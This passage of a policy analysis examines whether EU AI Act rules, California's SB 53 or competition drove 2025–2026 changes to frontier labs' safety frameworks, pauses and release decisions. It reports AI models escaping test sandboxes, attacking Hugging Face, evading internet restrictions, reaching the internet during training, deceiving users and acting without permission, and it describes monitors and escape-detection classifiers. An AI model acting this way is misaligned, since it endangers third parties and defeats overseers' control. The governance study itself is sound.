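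The announcement does not mention harmful manipulation or the Code. As a signatory, Anthropic must assess manipulation, and the Framework it gives the AI Office may well cover that risk. But the omission suggests that California's law shaped what Anthropic published that December more than the Code did.

Anthropic's largest change was to its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Version 3.0, from February 2026, nearly seven months after the EU duties began to apply, removed a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This changed the rule for deciding when to pause and made a pause less likely.

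The Code is an unlikely cause. It does not ask companies to weaken such pledges, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Meta did so even though, unlike the other two, it has not signed the Code. Competition is a better explanation, since some of the companies explicitly made their promises depend on what competitors do.

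The Code did not prevent the change because it leaves companies room to revise their own criteria. Under Measure 4.2, signatories base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they judge its systemic risks acceptable, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). A company that judged a risk unacceptable could not justify going ahead by pointing to a competitor. But companies largely decide for themselves what counts as acceptable, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* noted in July 2025. A company could therefore change its criteria and release a riskier model while still following the rule.

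Anthropic may also have kept a stricter rule in the confidential Framework, though outsiders cannot check this. If it did, removing the pledge from the voluntary policy would have changed what Anthropic promised the public but not what it had told the AI Office.

One argument for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the published framework is that a company can use it to try out a demanding idea without risking a fine each time it falls short. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a company that had to put every ambition into that framework might promise less.

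The disadvantage is that the regulator and the researchers may work from different texts. If the compliance framework sets a lower standard, the company can satisfy the regulator while abandoning a stricter commitment elsewhere. If lawyers maintain the compliance framework and researchers the voluntary policy, a change the AI Office obtains in one may never reach the other. A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the separation was unnecessary, and tentatively welcomed Google's decision to keep a single framework.

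### Google DeepMind and harmful manipulation

Google has only one published framework, so changes it makes for regulators appear in the same policy that guides its tests. Version 2.0, from February 2025, covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which models hide aims their developers did not intend, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Google added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code listed it as a risk that signatories must assess.

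The timing is consistent with the Code having caused the addition, but Google gave another reason. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the addition built on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. They credited collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government for the update as a whole, and did not mention the Code. Both explanations may be true, since Google could have studied manipulation for its own reasons and then turned the research into a formal threshold because it had signed a code that required one.

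The threshold is a "critical capability level", Google's term for an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to assess the remaining risk, write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and obtain internal approval. Google, like OpenAI, calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

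Google also changed its tests. A company representative told Axios that it had developed a new set of manipulation evaluations involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) described such a study in March. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use no AI, a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, or a model without such explicit steering. Afterwards, the researchers measured changes in attitudes and behaviour and debriefed the participants.

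This is the clearest case of a frontier-risk team doing new work on a subject the Code requires. The work is also expensive because every new model may need fresh human participants, whereas a set of hacking tasks can run automatically. OpenAI also signed the Code but prefers to deal with manipulation mainly by monitoring after release. The Code may have prompted both companies to include manipulation in their frameworks, but only Google publicly set a threshold and linked it to human studies, probably because of its earlier research.

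A change in version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, matches the Code more exactly. RAND, a research organisation, has a scale that ranks defences by the strength of the attackers they can withstand. Google raised its recommended security standard from one based on RAND's Level 2 to "Security Level 2+" for models with dangerous abilities in manipulation, cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that the purpose is to protect against non-state actors and insiders, which are the attackers the Code tells signatories to plan for at a minimum.

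The extra measures may include background checks, dedicated teams for insider threats, and exercises that simulate well-funded attackers. But Google notes that its actual security may often exceed the levels it recommends, so the new standard may describe protections that were already in place. Google can also accept weaker security if it judges that level adequate, for example because similar models have the same protection.

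The same version introduces "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not yet severe. One level covers models that are aware enough of their situation and good enough at avoiding basic oversight that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches this level, Google will periodically assess the risk it poses, including from high-risk uses inside the company. The frontier-risk unit therefore has a new threshold to test for and repeated assessments to carry out once a model reaches it.

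It is less clear how the unit should apply these thresholds. The GovAI reviewer found the definition of the stealth and awareness level vague, and noted that Google does not explain which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the tracked and critical levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", a distinction Google does not explain either. The reviewer also criticised the new governance section for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

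Google's release rules also leave room for judgement. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a competitor already offers a similar model with few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That may be true of each release on its own, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all.

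### A European signatory and an American company that refused

The French developer Mistral has signed the Code but is not among the twelve companies METR lists as having published frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F for its safety framework and advised it to publish a full one. There are no public versions of Mistral's framework from before and after the Code to compare.

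Mistral may still have a Framework, since signatories send theirs to the AI Office in confidence and need not always publish a summary. It may have written a detailed document that only the regulator has seen, or a poor one, or the AI Office may still be asking for it. Public frameworks therefore reveal little about a company like Mistral, whose only duty to write one comes from the EU.

Meta is a useful comparison because it refused to sign the Code but kept revising its framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 1.1 dates from 14 July 2025, four days after the Code appeared and four days before Meta announced its refusal. By June 2026 Meta had published a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks and how those risks could lead to harm, and with provisions on loss of control. The Institute still asked for measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta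 follows the framework.

Meta's revisions suggest that a company can expand its framework without signing the Code. But Meta is a poor control group, because the AI Act binds it too. METR (2026) notes that Meta must show compliance by other adequate means, and Meta would naturally borrow from the Code when doing so. It also faces pressure from California, its competitors and public opinion.

xAI signed the Code's safety chapter and published a version of its framework on 20 August 2025. A year later the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, and gave the framework a lower grade than Meta's. A frontier-risk unit could report that a model had crossed such a threshold without anything in the public framework obliging managers to respond. Signing was evidently not enough to produce a stronger public document than a non-signatory's.

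### Whether the changes came from Brussels or California

SB 53 is the most serious alternative explanation for changes to the frameworks since late 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on those risks when they release a new model. Its stricter duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are subject to both SB 53 and the AI Act.

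METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) helps show where the Code and SB 53 overlap. METR wrote this template for an imaginary developer, and the August 2025 version draws mainly on the Code. The November version also covers SB 53, and its key shows which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which from neither.

Adding SB 53 required few changes to the template. The August version already had sections on risk tiers, security, evaluation standards, Model Reports, internal responsibilities and updates. The main new section covers reports on risks from the company's own use of its models. A developer that had prepared for the Code would therefore have had most of the material for a Californian framework, and one that had prepared for California first would have had much of what the Code requires. METR warns that the template may not fully comply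 with either the Code or SB 53, so the comparison is only a guide.

Because the Code and SB 53 overlap, most changes could come from either, and only the differences between them help to show which. According to METR, SB 53 does not cover harmful manipulation and lets companies describe their own security practices, whereas the Code requires them to assess manipulation and to defend against insiders and non-state attackers. The Code also has stricter requirements for evaluators' access and outside testing. SB 53 requires more publication, as well as summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

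The definition of loss of control in OpenAI's framework shows the influence of both the Code and California's SB 53. It starts with the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which follows the Code. It then adds conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which follows SB 53. The framework's examples of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, are also close to SB 53's thresholds.

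The table applies these differences to the main revisions. The last column gives only the more likely source of each revision, because none of the companies has published the internal discussions behind its changes.

| Company and change | What it altered | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|
| Google, manipulation level (September 2025) | A threshold, with new tests | The Code and Google's own research |
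| Anthropic, compliance framework (December 2025) | Mainly description, with legal force in California | SB 53 |
| Anthropic, removal of the pause pledge (February 2026) | A decision rule, which became weaker | Competition |
| Google, Security Level 2+ (April 2026) | A recommended standard, perhaps already met | The Code |
| Google, level for stealth and awareness (April 2026) | A threshold and recurring assessments | Either law, or more capable models |
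| OpenAI, manipulation (May 2026) | Description | The Code |
| OpenAI, loss-of-control tiers (May 2026) | Exploratory thresholds | Both laws |
| OpenAI, oversight by the Irish board (May 2026) | Formal responsibility | EU law |

Mistral's silence fits the view that SB 53 did more than the Code to get developers to publish their frameworks. If Mistral falls below the Californian thresholds for computation or revenue, it is the only developer in these cases that no law clearly requires to publish one. But several American companies had published theirs before either law applied, many after promising to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic still lists the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct among the promises related to its frameworks.

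California's law also drew on existing practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more demanding state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish more detailed frameworks than California does, which will make the EU's influence even harder to isolate.

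### How independent reviewers score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt established risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 assessments, one per company and criterion, includes a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and suggested improvements.

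Anthropic received the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice found for every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in risk governance, at 75% versus 20%. More than half of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

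The criteria measure frameworks against older industries, so these low scores do not mean that the companies broke the Code. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But some weaknesses concern subjects the Code covers. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Months after the Code asked for measurable thresholds, the published frameworks still gave a regulator little basis for disputing a company's judgement that a risk was acceptable.

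The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. Without a log of changes, readers cannot tell whether a company dropped a test because it had found a better one or because the test was inconvenient. The AI Office should find this easier to judge, because signatories must send it a log with each Framework update. OpenAI has also promised to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of a material update to its governance framework.

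The Future of Life Institute published the latest grades in its July 2026 index. Seven experts graded developers on evidence collected up to 3 June, six days after OpenAI published its governance framework, and the Institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C-, xAI D and Mistral F. The Institute found that five developers, including Meta, had published or expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the new versions still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

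Changes in the index since the winter of 2025 do not show a benefit from signing. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the same grades. But these grades cover much more than frameworks, and the Institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so a signatory's framework could have improved while its overall grade fell.

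Both sets of scores also depend heavily on what companies choose to write down. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework contained a commitment, not how well the company carried it out, and they warn that documents may not reflect practice. A company could raise its score by promising an internal audit that never takes place. Google, by contrast, began its manipulation research before its framework mentioned the risk, so anyone relying on the framework would date the work too late.

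## Whether company decisions in 2026 followed the regulator's questions

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI halted tests and training runs, moved engineers to security work, and cancelled the release of a model. These decisions change a frontier-risk team's work more directly than a revised framework does.

The AI Office wrote to developers at a time when they had many other reasons to worry about safety. A claim that it influenced a decision is convincing if the decision passes four tests:

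- the company decided after the regulator had contacted it;
- the decision matches what the regulator asked about;
- someone involved names the regulator as a reason;
- no other cause explains the decision as well.

It is easy to check whether a company's decision came after a formal request, but harder to check whether it came after the earlier compliance dialogues, because the Commission has not published their dates or agendas. Almost any decision in 2026 came after some contact with the regulator, so that contact is better evidence of influence if it concerned the same subject as the decision.

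### Decisions and contacts in order

| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic | Starts a company-wide security effort and later moves about 150 engineers to it |
| Early May | OpenAI | Starts offering its cyber models to EU and national agencies |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic | Starts reviewing records of its own tests |
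| By 31 July | EU | Commission officials confirm that both companies have briefed them |
| 2 August | EU | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 10 August | US Congress | A member writes to Anthropic about its incidents |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 24 August | EU | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Describes its pauses and new rules for outside testers |
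| 12 September | Anthropic, OpenAI | Pledge to embed outside evaluators |
| 20 September | OpenAI | A model in training reaches the internet, and OpenAI stops work on its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | News breaks that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Proposes safety cases for training |
| 6 November | EU | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their incidents |

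The AI Office may have asked about the incidents before November. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that officials had found the documents volunteered by both companies insufficient and had sent them requests about the incidents. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin that week (security, external evaluation and monitoring) were the same as those in the August requests, and she later described the November questions as a further step.

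Euronews may therefore have been describing the August letters. There could also have been a separate letter in October, since Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* links the requests to advice from the AI Office's scientific panel, which met on 9 October, after every company decision in the table.

### Anthropic's pauses and staff moves

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress from Texas, wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after the incidents the company stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. For several weeks it also halted its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks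 where a model learns by trial and error.

During the pauses, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and wrote new rules for outside testers. Under these rules, testers should cut off internet access by default, have the model try to break out under close supervision before testing begins, and tell the model which targets are out of bounds.

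The AI Office probably had little influence on Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic was in touch with the Commission by the end of July, but it attributes its investigation to OpenAI's disclosure and does not mention any EU body. The formal requests came on 24 August, too late to explain measures that Anthropic described a week later as the past month's work. The requests also match the pause only in part. Officials asked how much access outside evaluators had, and Anthropic had temporarily removed some of that access.

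The transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work has an even weaker connection to the regulator. Anthropic says the effort began in early April and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as part of the response to the July incidents. Researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

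Of the decisions in the table, this is the clearest case of a company changing its staff's priorities. The EU was seeking access to Anthropic's model Mythos around that time, and the decision fits the AI Act's duty to protect models against cyberattack, which had applied since August 2025. But Anthropic says it made the change because Mythos had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers, employees were using many more autonomous agents, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly.

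Both companies had also paused work for safety reasons before the AI Office could fine anyone. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month after finding that it had accidentally trained some models on their own chains of thought. It then flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the company suspended internal access to a model whose failures its existing tests had missed. A pause in August is therefore weak evidence that enforcement changed either company's habits.

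### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI announced its pause six days before the AI Office sent its first formal requests. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework.

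The case for EU influence is stronger for the monitoring OpenAI added at the same time. On 31 July a Commission official said the incidents showed the importance of monitoring by developers, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By 18 August OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to its more capable models. It had previously concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest. The new system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

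The official's remark and OpenAI's decision concerned the same subject, and the companies may have heard more in private. But a group of agents had just attacked another company from inside a test, which gave OpenAI reason enough to watch its agents more closely without prompting from the Commission. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) again attributes the delays to the incident and the company's own framework, without naming a regulator.

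It is also unclear how far the AI Office would try to police training. The Commission counts pre-training as part of a model's lifecycle, but an official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. A company that believed the official would have little reason to fear a penalty for a dangerous test that stayed contained, but it would still have a reason to prevent escapes. The Act could therefore have strengthened the case for a pause even on this narrower reading.

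American inquiries may also explain some of the companies' behaviour. Casar asked Anthropic on 10 August how often its models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year and whether it had told any government. The AI Office asked a similar question about the number of incidents almost three months later. Anthropic replied to Casar on 24 August, the day the AI Office sent its first requests, but he complained that it had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions.

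By September, California's attorney general and a coalition of Republican attorneys general were also investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's summary of Politico's reporting (*OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*). These investigations may have influenced later decisions, but they became public too late to be an obvious cause of the August pause.

Staff and competitors also pressured the companies. Anthropic wrote that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of AI development. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The two companies were competing partly over which one customers and officials would consider safer.

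### The September decisions

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and his company committed to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), by the news agency ANI. Less than three weeks earlier, the AI Office had asked developers how much access they gave external evaluators. Of the September decisions, these pledges most closely match the AI Office's questions.

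But the incidents had already led both companies to seek outside scrutiny. OpenAI had published METR's independent review of the Hugging Face attack, and on 31 August Anthropic wrote that it planned to have its own incidents reviewed by METR. The Commission also did not claim credit for Amodei's proposals. When journalists asked about them, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, as Soares reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then announced that she would bring leading developers together to discuss the pace of AI, so the companies were influencing the Commission's agenda at least as visibly as the reverse.

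OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models again after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September. The stoppage lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that OpenAI's monitoring detected the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The breach was such a specific and recent cause that a regulator's letter from August explains little of the decision to stop.

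OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour in tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and notes that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

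This is still the kind of decision the Code is meant to influence. If OpenAI had released the model in the EU, it would have had to explain to the AI Office why the added deception was acceptable, and that may have been one more reason not to release it. But a model that misleads customers about what it has done is a poor product in any market, and OpenAI had less need to release this one because it had released the previous version less than a month earlier.

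A day after the news about Astra, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They recommend checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and pausing dangerous runs automatically. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the guidelines came from what it had learned.

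By 18 November, twelve days after the AI Office asked about the incidents, OpenAI had gone further. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to public release. But OpenAI says it began strengthening its safeguards in July, before the AI Office asked.

Safety cases resemble the justification a company must include in its Model Report, although the AI Office did not ask for them in the reported requests. OpenAI could save work on its next report to the AI Office by reusing a written argument from an internal review. This may have made the format more attractive, but it does not show that the company would have reviewed its training runs differently without the Act.

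### Where EU rules plausibly mattered more

EU law has affected some releases. The Centre for the Governance of AI examined 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom, according to *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om*, an article about the study on the Croatian news site tportal. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding 26% of its releases in the EU. Anthropic released the web application for Claude 3 Opus 71 days later in the EU than in the United States.

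Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases (about 82%) where a release was delayed or did not happen. The 68 cases probably cover both the EU and the United Kingdom, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. However, the main obstacle was data protection law, which a frontier-risk unit does not normally handle. The researchers expected any effect of the AI Act to appear only in later years, and their data end before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

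The comparison with Britain is still useful because its data protection law closely resembles the EU's. The researchers attribute the greater obstacles in the EU to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the rules apply to language models. If they are right, a regulator's behavior can change a company's release decisions even when the law is much the same. But a delayed release does not mean that anyone did more safety testing.

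European agencies also gained access to models. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had worked with EU and national cyber agencies since early May to equip them with its most advanced cyber models. Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both decisions came before the AI Office could demand access. Politics and the prospect of European customers may have mattered as much as the approaching deadline. OpenAI offered its models to help agencies defend against attacks, not to let officials check its compliance.

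Serious incident reports are more directly connected to the Act. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI filed a report with the Commission that the law may not have required. The report was presumably about the Hugging Face incident, which Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers reportable while warning that future incidents may not be. Without the Act, OpenAI would have had no reason to prepare such a report.

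OpenAI did not file a formal report for every escape. In May, its models used RubyGems, a platform for programmers, to get around internet restrictions during testing. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. The law does not clearly define how serious an incident must be to require one, and OpenAI described what its agents did on the platform as harmless. The case supports the view that companies told the Commission about their largest incidents but not necessarily about smaller ones.

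New tests for risks named in the Code are harder to attribute to the EU. Google's human studies of manipulation remain the most likely example of its influence. Anthropic added several evaluations to its pre-release testing, including a hacking task with no permitted solution, which may lead the model to attack something else. OpenAI built a similar test, in which its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra did so in none. The two companies' tests concern loss of control, which the Code's signatories must assess, but the companies designed them in response to the summer's incidents.

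### What the people involved have said

People close to these decisions have publicly explained some of them, but have given no figures for the time safety staff spend on the AI Office. Jain's explanation for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest to a frontier-risk unit's own account, and it concerns only test results. She has an interest in showing that her team's findings can stop a release, but her account is specific and reflects badly enough on the model that OpenAI had little reason to invent it.

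Some accounts of researchers' views are second-hand. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told Soares that even staff at AI companies felt "powerless to control the pace of change". He was arguing that current safeguards are inadequate, so he had reason to stress their frustration. If he is right, staff pressure may explain less about the pauses than the number of staff who signed the letter suggests.

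Anthropic's new rules require outside evaluators to test their own environments and monitor every run, which gives them more work. Anthropic says it introduced the rules because of the incidents. If the extra checks delay the evaluators' reports, the AI Office may receive those reports later.

The lawyer Mätzler writes that the first formal requests were less simple than their title suggested. He says the AI Office expected companies to have used the preceding year to draft documents, appoint representatives and sign the Code or find another way to comply. His firm benefits if providers believe that answering the regulator is difficult. His account is credible on how companies prepared documents, but it does not cover what researchers test.

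Commission officials have the opposite incentive, since they would like their dialogues to have worked. But Euractiv reported that in September they were still assessing security improvements that AI companies had recently made. This suggests that the companies chose at least some of the measures before the regulator examined them. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, urged the Commission to give the AI Office the support to act "immediately". He wants the law to succeed, so his impatience suggests that he had not seen much effect by then.

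OpenAI has credited EU rules with shaping its governance. Two days before enforcement began, it wrote that it had strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework" and would keep "learning from regulators". But much of the safety work it listed, such as the Preparedness Framework, was older than the Code. The clearest practical change it linked to an EU commitment was wider labelling of AI-generated content, which falls under a separate code. OpenAI's Global Affairs team published the statement, and the company had good reason to sound cooperative so close to enforcement.

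Anthropic has been much more specific about other government bodies. It wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that American and British government testers had "materially improved" the security of its systems. Developers will evidently credit officials for technical help, so their silence about the AI Office is weak evidence that it has not prompted similar improvements. The evidence is weak because the American and British testers work with Anthropic voluntarily and cannot fine it under the AI Act, whereas telling the public that the AI Office had found a weakness could amount to admitting a breach.

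Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received any of the formal requests, and none had answered by the time it published, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

### How dialogue could work without leaving a trace

The best argument for the AI Office's influence is that companies act before it has to ask. Suppose a research manager is deciding in May 2026 whether to pay for better monitoring of tests. She knows that a Model Report will have to describe the company's safeguards and that the AI Office can issue fines from August. In an informal meeting, an official seemed unimpressed by the current arrangements. The manager approves the monitoring in June. The company can then easily answer the official's next question, and the AI Office sees no need for a formal request.

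The four tests would miss this decision, since this kind of dialogue leaves less evidence the better it works. The manager acted before any dated request, and outsiders could not compare her decision with a conversation they knew nothing about. The company would probably present the monitoring as its own idea, which would be plausible because monitoring makes tests safer whether or not a regulator is interested.

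Enforcement powers could also change how a company reacts to an accident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's managers had to consider that a second escape might bring a fine or restrictions in the EU, as well as embarrassment and harm to others. That risk might have led them to pause training for longer than they otherwise would have. Outsiders would then attribute the whole pause to the attack, even if the risk of enforcement had added a few days.

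Several facts fit this explanation. OpenAI's governance framework, which came before any formal request, covers some risks from the company's internal use of models. Both companies told the Commission early about their July incidents, and OpenAI may have filed a report it was not required to file. Some developers also did not receive a letter in August because they had been in close dialogue with the regulator.

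However, these examples mostly concern documents and disclosure. If anticipating the regulator's questions had strongly influenced how the companies ran their tests, they should have fixed some of the weaknesses behind the July incidents before July. But OpenAI was not monitoring all the training runs in which its models used tools. Anthropic admitted that its spring security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, and that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Its earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months.

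By July, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks had applied for almost a year. Officials may have raised the containment of tests and failed to persuade the companies, or they may have spent their meetings on other subjects. They could also have prevented worse accidents that outsiders will never hear about.

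## What studies of other supervised industries found

Banks, factories and university laboratories have worked under supervision for decades. Researchers have studied its effects by comparing thousands of them or by spending years inside one. Similar studies of AI developers aren't possible because there are too few developers and their supervision is too recent.

The Code of Practice requires companies to study their own risks, plan how to reduce them and check that the plan works, but mostly lets them choose the limits and methods. Legal scholars call this management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes earlier examples in food safety, chemical accidents and pollution prevention. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that the approach suits AI because models have too many uses, and change too quickly, for regulators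 to fix detailed limits in advance. It compares the approach to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but protects other people only if someone holds it. In other industries, results depended heavily on whether regulators kept up their oversight of companies.

### Banks that receive more supervision

Comparing closely supervised banks with other banks would be misleading, because supervisors spend more time on troubled banks. At the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervisors spend two to three times as many hours on the banks they consider riskiest as on highly rated ones. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoided much of this problem by using the Federal Reserve's geography.

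The Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. In December 2014, the largest banking group in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank can therefore be among the most important in its district even if similar banks are unremarkable elsewhere. Hirtle and colleagues expected supervisors to concentrate on the largest banks in their own district, and time records from 2006 to 2014 showed that they spent more than twice as many hours on roughly the top five in each district as would be expected from those banks' size, complexity, performance and risk rating.

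The researchers then matched these banks with similar ones that were not among the largest in their districts. The share of bad loans was about 15–25% lower at the closely supervised banks, and their earnings fluctuated less. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9–10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which the researchers consider equivalent to 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

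The main weakness is that a leading local bank may be safer for other reasons, such as weaker competition. Hirtle and colleagues tried to account for this but accept that it could explain part of the result. Their method also leaves out the very largest banks, because no similar bank exists in another district. OpenAI and Google are more like those banks than the medium-sized ones in the study, so the result may not apply to them.

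Other banking research gives some support. A study by Delis and colleagues, cited on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that bank risk fell after public enforcement actions. *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues, 2020) reports that the benefits of supervision emerge in downturns, so researchers should judge it over a full economic cycle. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a downturn might be a determined attempt to misuse a model, so a year without one would reveal little about whether supervision had worked.

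Hirtle and colleagues did not observe how supervision reduced risk. They suggest that risk managers may have gained influence, that requests for data may have led banks to build better information systems, and that supervisors may have passed good practice from one bank to another. The AI Office could also pass good practice between developers. An official who had read how one developer contains its tests could ask another why its containment was weaker, as long as the question did not reveal a trade secret.

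Federal Reserve supervisors have more power behind their informal advice than the AI Office does. They can confidentially direct a bank to fix a particular weakness, usually by a set date, and a bank that doesn't may face a public enforcement action, a fine or limits on its growth. The AI Office can raise a weakness in a meeting, but it must evaluate the model before it can formally request a safeguard against a systemic risk.

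### Laws that require companies to plan

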